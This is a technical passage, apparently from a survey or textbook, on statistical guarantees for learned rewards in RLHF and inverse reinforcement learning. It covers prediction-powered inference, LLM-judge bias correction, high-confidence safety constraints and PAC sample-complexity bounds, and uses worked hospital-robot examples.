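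## Certificates computed on a predicted reward

The exact bounds of the previous section require a log of actual rewards. For a language model this log is usually small, because a person has to read and score every response, whereas a learned reward can score a million responses overnight. One can instead fill the log with predicted rewards and run the same test. All the test's conditions can still hold, but the result then bounds the predicted reward rather than the actual one.

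### Predicted return and prediction error

Write R̂ for the learned reward. Returns are linear in the reward, meaning that adding two rewards together adds their returns. Since R* = R̂ − (R̂ − R*), it follows that

V(π; R*) = V(π; R̂) − V(π; R̂ − R*).

A policy's true return equals its predicted return minus its average prediction error. The predicted return and the error are both averaged over the policy's own behavior, and the error is positive when the learned reward is higher than the true reward.

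Suppose a company runs a new language model on 10,000 prompts, and a learned reward gives each response a score between 0 and 1. The mean score is 0.812. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 0.012, so the company reports a mean of at least 0.80. If the learned reward overrates this model's responses by 0.15 on average, the true mean is about 0.66. With a million prompts, the margin would fall to 0.001 and the reported bound would rise to 0.811, but the true mean would still be about 0.66. More outputs reduce the uncertainty about the predicted return but not the prediction error.

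*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates the choice between many biased automatic ratings and a few unbiased human labels. A system is right 73.3% of the time, but an automatic rater approves only 70% of its answers. With 5,000 automatic ratings, the usual 95% interval runs from about 69% to 71% and excludes the true rate. A hundred human labels avoid this bias, but their interval extends almost 9 percentage points either way. Because the rater was too harsh, a lower bound based on its ratings would still hold. Overrating invalidates a lower bound, and searching for a policy with a high score tends to produce overrating, as a later section describes.

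The prediction error also differs from policy to policy. Suppose the ward robot has learned a weight on time of 1/2 when the nurse's true weight is 1/4. The learned cost of a route then exceeds its true cost by 1/4 × (minutes − patients disturbed), which is 0.25 for route A and 2.25 for route B. The robot takes A, which has a learned cost of 3.5 and a true cost of 3.25. A certificate that the cost is at most 3.5 would be correct, but route B's true cost is 2.25, so the robot still has a policy loss of 1. The error in comparing two policies is the difference between their prediction errors.

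### High-confidence safety constraints for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, bring the Seldonian scheme to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from people's comparisons. They start from an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and for harmfulness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmfulness comparisons train a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Their own method, HC-RLHF, then has three steps:

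1. It splits the prompts into a set for training and a set for the safety test.
2. On the training prompts, it looks for a language model with a high learned reward that stays close to the starting model and satisfies: mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ. The user sets the threshold τ.
3. The resulting candidate answers the test prompts, C scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the mean cost. The algorithm returns the candidate only if the bound is at most τ.

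The pessimism comes from K. With 4,000 test prompts and a permitted failure probability of 10%, the margin in the safety test is about 0.02 standard deviations. Training requires twice that margin, plus four times the corresponding margin for a single training batch. The larger margin compensates for overfitting to the training prompts, which would otherwise often make the candidate fail the test.

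The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that g ≤ 0 for whatever the algorithm returns, where

g = expected value of C(prompt, response) − τ.

So the certificate applies to the learned cost, not to the harm that people would see. The proof requires each test score to be an unbiased estimate of g, which is true because g is defined using the same function C that produces the scores. Human judgments are used earlier, to train C, but the theorem takes the trained function as given and no step of the proof compares it with a human judgment. If C counted the words in a response, the same proof would certify that the responses are short. The proof also relies on the t-test's normality assumption, which an appendix avoids by using Hoeffding's inequality when the costs have known bounds.

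A threshold of zero is hard to interpret even as a statement about C. The cost model is a Bradley–Terry model, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises the related objection that such a cost model must assign a higher cost to one of two responses even when both are harmless. Its own cost model is a classifier trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which at least gives the score a fixed reference point.

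The experiments used three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. The guarantee was tested by running the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts with τ = 0. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the threshold on a large held-out set. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just inside the permitted 10%. Because every candidate passed, the trials don't show whether the test would reject a bad one. In a single run at each of five thresholds from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Both experiments used C itself to measure safety.

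The only outside check used a different model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. On 100 new prompts, it rated the HC-RLHF version of LLaMA3.2-3B more harmless than the Safe RLHF version 46 times and less harmless 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time. The judge favored the HC-RLHF version more clearly on helpfulness, 55 to 30. The harmlessness result is some evidence that the learned cost tracks harm, but the judge is also a predictor and makes errors.

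The paper states that its guarantee holds only if prompts come from the same distribution in deployment as in training. It warns that harmful prompts may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to evade detection. An appendix also notes that carelessly optimizing a learned reward can raise its score while the real quality of the responses falls. The theorem has no term for this effect, and would need one even if the prompt distribution never changed.

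### Correcting with fresh human labels

The missing term is an average, so a random sample can estimate it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many predictions with a few trusted labels. Let the new policy produce N outputs that only the learned reward f scores, and n further outputs that people score as well, with human scores Y. The estimate of the true mean is

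θ̂ = (average of f over the N outputs) − (average of f − Y over the n outputs),

and the 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N).

As in the doubly robust estimator, the errors of f cancel on average, however bad f is.

In the company's case, N is 10,000 and the mean prediction is 0.812. Suppose people score 400 more responses, f exceeds their scores by 0.15 on average, and the standard deviation is 0.3 for the predictions and 0.2 for the differences. The estimate is then 0.662, with an interval from about 0.64 to 0.68. The company can report a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.645 instead of 0.80. Unlimited additional prompts would reduce the interval's half-width only from 0.0205 to 0.0196, since nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 labels. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, human labels alone would require about 1,120 responses to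 reach a half-width of 0.0205.

That interval is valid only in the limit of large samples. The paper also proves a finite-sample version, which bounds the two averages separately and divides δ between them. With Hoeffding's inequality, the lower bound falls to 0.51, because the differences f − Y can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of the scores. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 400 human scores alone, if they too averaged 0.662, would give 0.60. The predictions help only because the differences have small variance, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take variance into account.

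Predictions can also fail to narrow the large-sample interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the exact variance when both the human and the automatic judge give yes-or-no verdicts. For example, people might approve 66% of responses and the judge 81%. If the judge wrongly approves 20% of all responses and wrongly rejects 5%, the variance of the correction per label is 0.25 − 0.15², or about 0.23. The human labels have a variance of 0.22, so using this judge saves no labels. If it wrongly approves 16% and wrongly rejects 1%, the bias is the same, but the variance of the correction drops to 0.15 and using the judge saves about a third of the labels.

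An analyst can guard against a poor judge by multiplying every prediction by a factor λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the estimator above, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. In practice, analysts usually choose λ from the data. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the predictions then reduce the error only if their correlation with the labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is only 0.05 with 400 labels, but it is 0.24 with 20.

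The guarantee has two conditions that are easy to violate. The labelled outputs must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, here the policy under evaluation. The learned reward must also be independent of the labels. If the company reuses the comparisons that trained the reward, f will fit them unusually well and the correction will be too small.

The correction also treats the human labels as the truth. If people overrate this policy's responses by 0.05 on average, the estimate converges to the true mean plus 0.05, so a reported 0.66 corresponds to a true mean of about 0.61. The interval still covers the average label such people would give. To cover the true reward, the company needs a separate limit on the labels' average bias, which it subtracts from its lower bound. Errors that average to zero only widen the interval, and a bias that is equal for two policies cancels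 when the company compares them. The section on demonstrator error discusses whether real raters' errors fit either case.

### Labels from a different model

Labelling fresh outputs for every new policy gets expensive when a company trains a new version each week. It is tempting to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. If the judge approves a share p of all answers, a share q₁ of the correct ones and rejects a share q₀ of the wrong ones, the true share of correct answers is

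(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This correction remains valid when the data change under an assumption that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls mild and realistic. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the assumption requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether an answer is correct, and not, for instance, on which model wrote it.

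Fiedler tested the assumption on biology questions with known answers, comparing the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points. The correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's. For Gemma, the denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 was only 0.09 with one of the judges, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Prediction-powered estimates with separate labels for each model had the right sign but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of the four intervals missed the true value.

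Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, reuse old labels more selectively. They have human labels on an older model's outputs, unlabelled outputs from a newer model, and an automatic judge's scores for both. The plain correction is off by the difference between the judge's average error on the old outputs and on the new ones. Importance weights would fix this in theory, but for long texts they are almost always near zero.

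Instead, the method represents each prompt and response as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then chooses non-negative weights for the labelled points, summing to 1, so that moving the weighted points onto the new model's points takes as little total distance as possible (an "optimal transport" problem). Since the weights are free, the cheapest plan matches every new output to its nearest labelled neighbour, although the software smooths this somewhat. The estimate is

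(average judge score on the new outputs) + Σ wᵢ × (human labelᵢ − judge scoreᵢ).

Each new output in effect inherits the judge's error on the most similar labelled output.

The tests used two public collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. Each run estimated how often people prefer the newer model's response to one from a pool of opponents, using 1,400 to 1,600 labels, all on responses from other models. In the Chatbot Arena tests, those responses came from Koala-13B, a much weaker system than the GPT models under evaluation. The automatic judge combined five models with fewer than 15 billion parameters each. The table gives the average absolute error over ten runs.

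| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Doubly robust, estimated ratios | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |
| True win rate | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.755 | 0.607 |

OTROPE did best in every column, though on RewardBench 2 its results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.046 and 0.077. In another test, on the mixture of Claude and human writers, extra labels helped little when they only trained the judge. The judge's uncorrected error was 0.252 with 800 labels and 0.256 with 1,600. With the weighted correction, the error was 0.144 with 800 labels and 0.071 with 1,600.

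The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. It requires labelled outputs near everything the new model writes, and it requires the judge's error to change smoothly between similar texts. Two solutions to a sum that differ only in the last digit can lie very close together, but a person will mark one right and the other wrong. An inaccurate judge may approve both, so its error changes abruptly between them. The theorems prove that the estimate converges to the truth but give no confidence interval, so OTROPE in its present form is a good way to estimate a win rate but cannot certify one. The proved rate includes a term N^(−1/d), where N is the number of outputs and d is the dimension of the space. In the 128 dimensions used in the experiments, halving this term would take 2¹²⁸ times as many outputs. A second theorem gives a better rate if the judge itself becomes accurate everywhere,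 which is hard to count on.

### Intervals for the learned reward itself

Some statisticians try to bound the prediction error from the training comparisons, without any fresh labels. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do this for raters who differ in reliability. They assume that a rater with characteristics x prefers response a to response b with probability

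1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x) × [r(a) − r(b)])).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a scale σ(x) for the rater. The scale works like c in Brown and Niekum's rule, except that it varies between raters and can be negative, which means that the rater tends to pick the worse response. The reward is a weighted sum θ·φ of known features φ of the prompt and response, and σ is likewise linear in known features of the rater. An algorithm alternates between improving the reward weights and improving the rater weights. With enough data and a good starting point, the estimated reward of a response is approximately normal around the true one, which gives the interval

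estimated reward ± 1.96 × √(φᵀS φ / n),

where n is the number of comparisons and S is a matrix estimated from the data. S allows for the extra uncertainty from having to learn σ as well.

In simulations with 200 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals for the rewards of four chosen responses contained the true value 91.7% to 94.3% of the time. With 600 comparisons, the range was 94.9% to 95.3%. The simulated raters followed exactly the model that the algorithm assumes, so these results confirm the mathematics but don't show whether people follow that model.

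The model was then fitted to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a data set with 1,500 raters in 75 countries. The reward used 2,048 features taken from a small language model. Raters somewhat familiar with language models had higher estimated reliability than the baseline group. The intervals for individual rewards were wide. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. The formula for this interval treats the errors in the two scores as independent, although both come from the same estimated weights. Similar responses share much of their error, which cancels in the difference, so the interval is probably wider than necessary.

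Such intervals can be used for a cautious form of best-of-N sampling, which picks the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. Across four variants of best-of-N and five values of N, the cautious version scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by a small margin. The scores came from another learned reward, Eurus-RM-7B.

When a policy's return is split into predicted return and prediction error, the same formula gives an interval for the average prediction error, because with a linear reward that error is the policy's average features multiplied by the error in the weights. The factor 1.96 is correct only for a policy chosen without using the estimated weights, but RLHF chooses its policy by maximizing the estimated reward. Under the same normal approximation, an interval that covers all policies at once replaces 1.96 with the square root of a chi-squared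 quantile, which is about 46 for 2,048 features. This makes the interval 24 times as wide, and matching the original width would take more than 500 times as many comparisons.

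## PAC guarantees for learning a reward

A hospital that plans to teach its robot by demonstration can use PAC guarantees to work out in advance how many demonstrations to record. It needs the fewest when it only wants the robot to do as well as the nurse who demonstrates the task, and more when it also wants to know what she was trying to achieve.

### Matching the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k features, each between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The learner knows the features and the dynamics but not the weights w. Let μ(π) be the list of the features' expected discounted totals under policy π. The return is then w·μ(π), and the gap between the robot's policy π and the demonstrator's policy π_E satisfies

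|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. A robot whose totals lie within ε of the demonstrator's therefore earns within ε of her return under every reward in the class, including the true one. Nobody has to find out which one that is.

Suppose the nurse takes route A on 40% of trips and route B on 60%. She averages 7 minutes and 1.2 disturbed patients. A robot that mixes the routes in the same proportions has the same average cost as she does, whatever the weights. Nothing in the argument requires her to be optimal. If her weight on time is 1/4, her trips cost 2.65 on average while route B costs 2.25, and the robot inherits her policy loss of 0.4. In general,

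loss(robot) ≤ loss(demonstrator) + ε,

and the theorem puts no limit on the demonstrator's loss.

To find such a policy, the algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then has totals within ε of the demonstrator's. The weights it finds need not resemble the true ones.

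In practice the algorithm has to estimate the demonstrator's totals from m recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

is enough for the robot's return to fall at most ε below the demonstrator's, with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality yields exactly this expression. Each total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). If all k averages are within ε/(2√k) of their expected values, the estimated list is within ε/2 of the true one, and dividing δ among 2k one-sided bounds gives the formula. With 10 features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 on returns of up to 10, and 95% confidence, it comes to about 12,000 trajectories. The number of states doesn't appear, because the learner never estimates anything state by state.

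The guarantee is two-sided, so the robot does almost as well as the demonstrator but also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by treating the problem as a game. They assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which means that the designer knows in which direction each feature matters. The learner picks a mixture of policies ψ, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that are worst for the learner relative to the demonstrator. The value of this game is

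v* = max over ψ of min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ(π_E)).

The game's value, v*, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then use the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. With enough data, the learner's return is at least the demonstrator's return plus v* − ε.

Suppose another nurse always takes a third route, which lasts 10 minutes and disturbs 1 patient. Feature matching would make the robot take that route too. Route B is one minute shorter and disturbs one fewer patient, so v* = 1 and this method makes the robot take B. For the nurse who mixes A and B, v* is 0, because any other mixture of those two routes is worse on either minutes or patients. The method also works without demonstrations, by maximising the worst-case return itself. It would then choose route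 A, whose worst-case return is −4, compared with −9 for B. For a nurse whose weight on time is 1/4, choosing A has a policy loss of 1.

Syed and Schapire's bound requires about 18/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) trajectories if other sources of error are negligible. With 100 features in the example above, this is 15,000 instead of 166,000. The number is smaller because the bound limits the largest error in any one total instead of the Euclidean length of all the errors. Syed and Schapire believe this improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The next section discusses how loose the bound is in practice.

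### Different rewards, same behaviour

Feature matching gives the robot a policy for this ward but doesn't establish what the nurse wants. This matters if, for example, a new corridor opens that takes 5 minutes and disturbs 1 patient. A nurse with a weight of 1/4 on time would use it because its weighted total is 2, lower than route B's 2.25. A nurse with a weight of 0 on time would stay with route B. Both nurses have taken route B every night so far, so no number of past demonstrations could tell them apart.

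Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. They describe the ambiguity through transformations of a reward R(s, a, s′), which may depend on the next state s′:

- **Potential shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at terminal states.
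- **Redistribution over next states** changes the rewards for the possible next states but preserves their expected value for each state and action.
- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive constant.

Shaping preserves behaviour because its terms cancel along a trajectory. Each step adds γΦ(s′), and the next step, after discounting, subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, so every policy's return from s₀ shifts by the same amount.

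We can illustrate these transformations in the ward with two-stage trips, no discounting, and w_t = 1/4. Route A has a penalty of 1 in the first stage and 2.25 in the second, while route B has a penalty of 2 and then 0.25. Half the time, a bed blocks the corridor on route B.

| Reward | A, stage 1 | A, stage 2 | B, stage 1 | B, stage 2 | Expected totals, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | −2.25 | −2 | −0.25 | −3.25, −2.25 |
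| Shaped, with Φ = 5 halfway along A | 4 | −7.25 | −2 | −0.25 | −3.25, −2.25 |
| Redistributed | −1 | −2.25 | 0 if clear, −4 if blocked | −0.25 | −3.25, −2.25 |
| Scaled by 10 | −10 | −22.5 | −20 | −2.5 | −32.5, −22.5 |

All four rewards make B the better route. The shaped reward includes a bonus of 4 for setting off along A, which is subtracted in the second stage. An engineer inspecting the learned reward could easily mistake this bonus for a preference for A. The redistributed reward is equivalent only while a bed blocks the corridor half the time, so a change in the environment could break the equivalence.

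*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists constant shifts, which add the same number to every reward. In a task that never ends, a constant shift is potential shaping with a constant Φ. In a task that ends, it can change behaviour, because a large enough bonus for every minute would make a slow route attractive.

Ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer in the intended use. Demonstrations by an optimal nurse meet this condition for choosing between A and B, but not for deciding whether to use the new corridor.

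### The feasible reward set

Since demonstrations cannot single out one reward, Metelli and colleagues estimate the whole feasible reward set. In their setting, episodes last H steps, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the demonstrator is optimal. Let V_h(s) be the return from following the demonstrator's policy from state s at step h onwards. Her policy is optimal if no single departure from it would help:

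r_h(s, a) + Σ p_h(s′|s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) ≤ V_h(s) for every s, a and h.

With her policy and the dynamics fixed, each V_h(s) is a weighted sum of rewards, so every condition is a linear inequality in the rewards. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of these inequalities. Ten states, two actions and ten steps give 200 inequalities in 200 unknowns. For a nurse who always takes route B, the only inequality is that A's reward is at most B's. In terms of her weights, this is the earlier condition w_t ≤ 3/8.

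One can also write the set down directly. Choose any function V that is zero after the last step and any non-negative function g, and let

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′|s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − g_h(s, a) × [1 if the demonstrator never takes a in s at step h, otherwise 0].

By backward induction from the last step, the demonstrator's actions then have value V_h(s), and any other action has value V_h(s) − g_h(s, a). The terms in V are potential shaping averaged over next states, and g is the penalty for departing from the demonstrator. Setting V and g to zero gives the zero reward.

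The formula assumes that the demonstrator takes only optimal actions, so it depends on which actions the demonstrator takes but not on how often. A single mistake can therefore change the feasible set. Kim and colleagues adapt feasible sets to imperfect demonstrators, which a later section covers.

Metelli and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards by their largest difference at any state, action and step. The distance between two sets is the Hausdorff distance: the farthest that any reward in either set lies from its nearest neighbour in the other. In their main results the learner knows the demonstrator's policy and can query a simulator at any state and action. Sampling all of them equally often then estimates the feasible set to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after about

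H³SA/ε² × (S + ln(1/δ))

samples, up to constants and logarithms. They also prove that every algorithm needs this many in the worst case, again up to logarithms. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H³ becomes H² in both results.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have the extra factor of S because the learner's estimated transition probabilities only have to be accurate enough to average the value function of one reward. The feasible set contains rewards with many different value functions, and the estimates have to be accurate for the worst of them. The lower bound uses a problem in which the demonstrator's action leads to many next states with equal probability, and every other action shifts these probabilities slightly up or down. The number of possible patterns of shifts grows exponentially with S, and the learner has to identify the pattern for each action.

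Over H steps, an error of ε in every reward can cause a policy loss of 2Hε. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, keeping the loss to 1 therefore requires ε = 0.05, for which the formula gives about 100 million samples. Steier's formula for ordinary reinforcement learning gave 20,000 episodes, or 200,000 steps. Part of the difference comes from requiring accuracy in every state, including those that hardly any policy reaches.

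Even 100 million samples would not bound the policy loss under the true reward R*. The theorem guarantees that the estimated set contains a reward close to R*, but not that the learner will pick it. The learner could instead pick the zero reward, which is feasible and makes every policy optimal. Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee relates to rules for selecting a single reward.

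Assumptions that narrow the set can also make it unstable. Suppose the demonstrator's action leads to state x slightly more than half the time and otherwise to state y, while the alternative leads to each exactly half the time. If rewards may depend only on the state, her choice implies that she likes x at least as much as y. A learner that estimates her action's probability of reaching x as slightly below one half will infer the reverse. Metelli and colleagues show that the true and estimated sets can then be at least 1 apart, however small the error in the dynamics. A learner therefore cannot learn the restricted set efficiently by estimating the dynamics, though other ways of learning state-only rewards may work.

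### Learning from recorded episodes

Hospitals are more likely to have records than a simulator that can start from any state. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, use a log of episodes that records the demonstrator's action in each visited state. If the nurse made the trips herself, the log already contains her actions.

They measure the distance between two rewards using a chosen policy. At each step, they compute how much the policy's value differs under the two rewards, averaged over the states the policy visits, so states it never reaches don't count. The distance is the largest of these averages. For every choice of V and g, they then compare their algorithm's estimated reward to the reward that the formula above gives under the true dynamics.

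The algorithm fills in the formula with estimated probabilities and subtracts a penalty, which is larger for state-action pairs with fewer records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting reward r̂ is nowhere higher than the correct reward r for the same V and g. Let π̂ be the best policy for r̂ and π* the best for r, and suppose r̂ undervalues π* by at most ε. Then

V(π̂; r) ≥ V(π̂; r̂) ≥ V(π*; r̂) ≥ V(π*; r) − ε.

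The first step holds because r̂ is never too high, the second because π̂ is the best policy for r̂, and the third because r̂ is accurate on π*. The argument doesn't require r̂ to be accurate on the behavior of π̂. A learner may miss an opportunity where the reward is too low, but it will favor behavior whose reward is overestimated.

In the worst case, this takes on the order of H⁴S²C/ε² episodes. C is a coverage coefficient like Steier's, but it is for the evaluated policy and averages the ratios instead of taking the largest. Zhao and colleagues reduce the number to H³S²/ε² when the log consists of the demonstrator's own trajectories, the evaluated policy is the demonstrator's, and the rewards lie between −1 and 1. Their lower bound for the general case is H²SC × min(S, A)/ε². The general upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with C and 1/ε, and also with S if there are at least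 as many actions as states. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, these expressions differ by a factor of 500.

In a second version, the learner asks the demonstrator for advice while exploring the environment. It needs about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, but the theorem requires ε to be at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 10⁻¹⁷ in the same example. The result therefore shows how the required number of episodes grows, but that number is too large to run in practice.

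A simpler calculation gives the number of demonstrations needed just to see every state the demonstrator ever visits. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the probability that N independent demonstrations miss at least one of S such states by S(1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the probability that a demonstration visits the rarest state. So ln(S/δ)/p demonstrations are enough to see every state with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten states, the rarest of which appears in 2% of demonstrations, 265 demonstrations suffice for 95% confidence. Demonstrations don't show what the demonstrator would do in states she never visits. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work that handles this by estimating one set inside the feasible set and another that encloses it.

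Pessimism doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the guarantee compares rewards with the same V and g, and the log isn't enough to determine which V and g describe the nurse. If the ward doesn't change, it is safe to make g positive everywhere, because that makes the nurse's actions the only optimal ones. But the robot would then just be copying her, which doesn't require a learned reward.

### The worst plausible reward from comparisons

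Comparisons can also show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Zhu and colleagues assume that each response has d known features φ and a reward θ·φ, and that raters choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the θ that makes the observed choices most probable.

Let xᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ over n comparisons. If the comparisons cover every direction that matters, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true θ lies in the ellipsoid

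(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ c × (d + ln(1/δ)) / (κ²n),

where c is an unspecified constant. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and long in the others. When some directions have no data at all, the full result adds a small regularising term. The factor κ equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins at the largest gap in reward that the model permits. It is 0.2 for a gap of 1 and 0.007 for a gap of 5, so allowing the larger gap multiplies the comparisons needed by almost 900. When one option nearly always wins, the results contain little information about the size of the gap.

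The earlier four-action problem shows how the shape of the ellipsoid matters. The true θ is (−1, 0.1), leaving out a third feature that is always zero. All but one of the n comparisons are between actions 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison is between actions 2 and 3, and action 2 has a 27% chance of winning it despite being worse. The table shows the results for large n when action 2 wins.

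| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Worst reward in the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about 1.5 | −0.9 or lower |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | about 1.4 | −1 or lower |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about 0.1 | slightly below 0.1 |

A greedy learner takes action 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. Further comparisons between those two actions cannot help, because only one comparison gives information about the first weight. The pessimistic learner scores each action by its lowest reward over all θ in the ellipsoid. Whenever the ellipsoid contains the true θ, this score is at most −0.9 for action 1, so the learner avoids it and takes action 4.

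The general proof follows the same three steps as the argument for r̂ above. It shows that the policy loss is at most of order Λ√(d/n), where Λ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy's features. The bound doesn't depend on how well they cover other policies. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The result extends to comparisons of whole trajectories, where the learner sums the features over each trajectory's steps.

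The learner should apply its pessimism to differences from a reference response, preferably a common one. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight. That weight doesn't affect which response is better, but uncertainty about it could make a pessimistic learner rate both arbitrarily low. Subtracting one response's features from both cancels the first feature, so this uncertainty no longer affects the ratings.

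If the reward is not linear in its parameters, as with a neural network, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data, and finding the worst reward in the confidence set may be impractical. They suggest that penalising a language model for moving away from its starting point, a common practice in training, serves a similar purpose to pessimism.

### When greedy learning is enough

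Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse that penalty. The learner maximises

expected reward − KL(π, π₀)/η,

where π₀ is the starting model and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from it. A large η means a weak penalty. For a reward r between 0 and 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(ηr). No response can then become more than exp(η) times as likely as it was under π₀, so an overrated response can attract only so much probability.

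Under this objective, greedy use of the estimated reward is enough, and the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The rate improves because the loss near the objective's maximum is proportional to the square of the error in the reward. Earlier work reached the same rate for Bradley–Terry preferences using pessimistic estimates. The new analysis also covers preferences that no single reward can explain, such as circular ones. In simulations, greedy learning performed about as well as the more elaborate methods.

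The new guarantee concerns the penalised objective, not the policy loss, so it is consistent with the four-action problem. Suppose one response is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and the starting model produces the good one once in a thousand attempts. With η = 5, the policy that maximises the penalised objective produces it only 13% of the time, for a policy loss of 0.87. With η = 10, it does so 96% of the time. Raising η weakens the penalty and so allows a better policy, but it also makes the guarantee that Wu and colleagues prove for learning online, with new comparisons in each round, much weaker. Their bound contains the factor exp(η), which rises from about 150 to 22,000 in this example.

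The table compares the main results. Only Zhu and colleagues' theorem directly bounds the policy loss under the true reward. The last column omits constants and logarithms, except for the confidence term in the third row.

| Theorem | Data | Main assumptions | What it bounds | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Demonstrations, known dynamics | Reward linear in k known features | Gap to the demonstrator's return | k/(ε(1 − γ))² trajectories |
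| Syed and Schapire | Demonstrations, known dynamics | As above, with known signs of the weights | Shortfall from the demonstrator's return plus v* | 1/(ε(1 − γ))² trajectories |
| Metelli and colleagues | Simulator, known demonstrator policy | Optimal demonstrator | Hausdorff distance between feasible sets | H³SA(S + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples |
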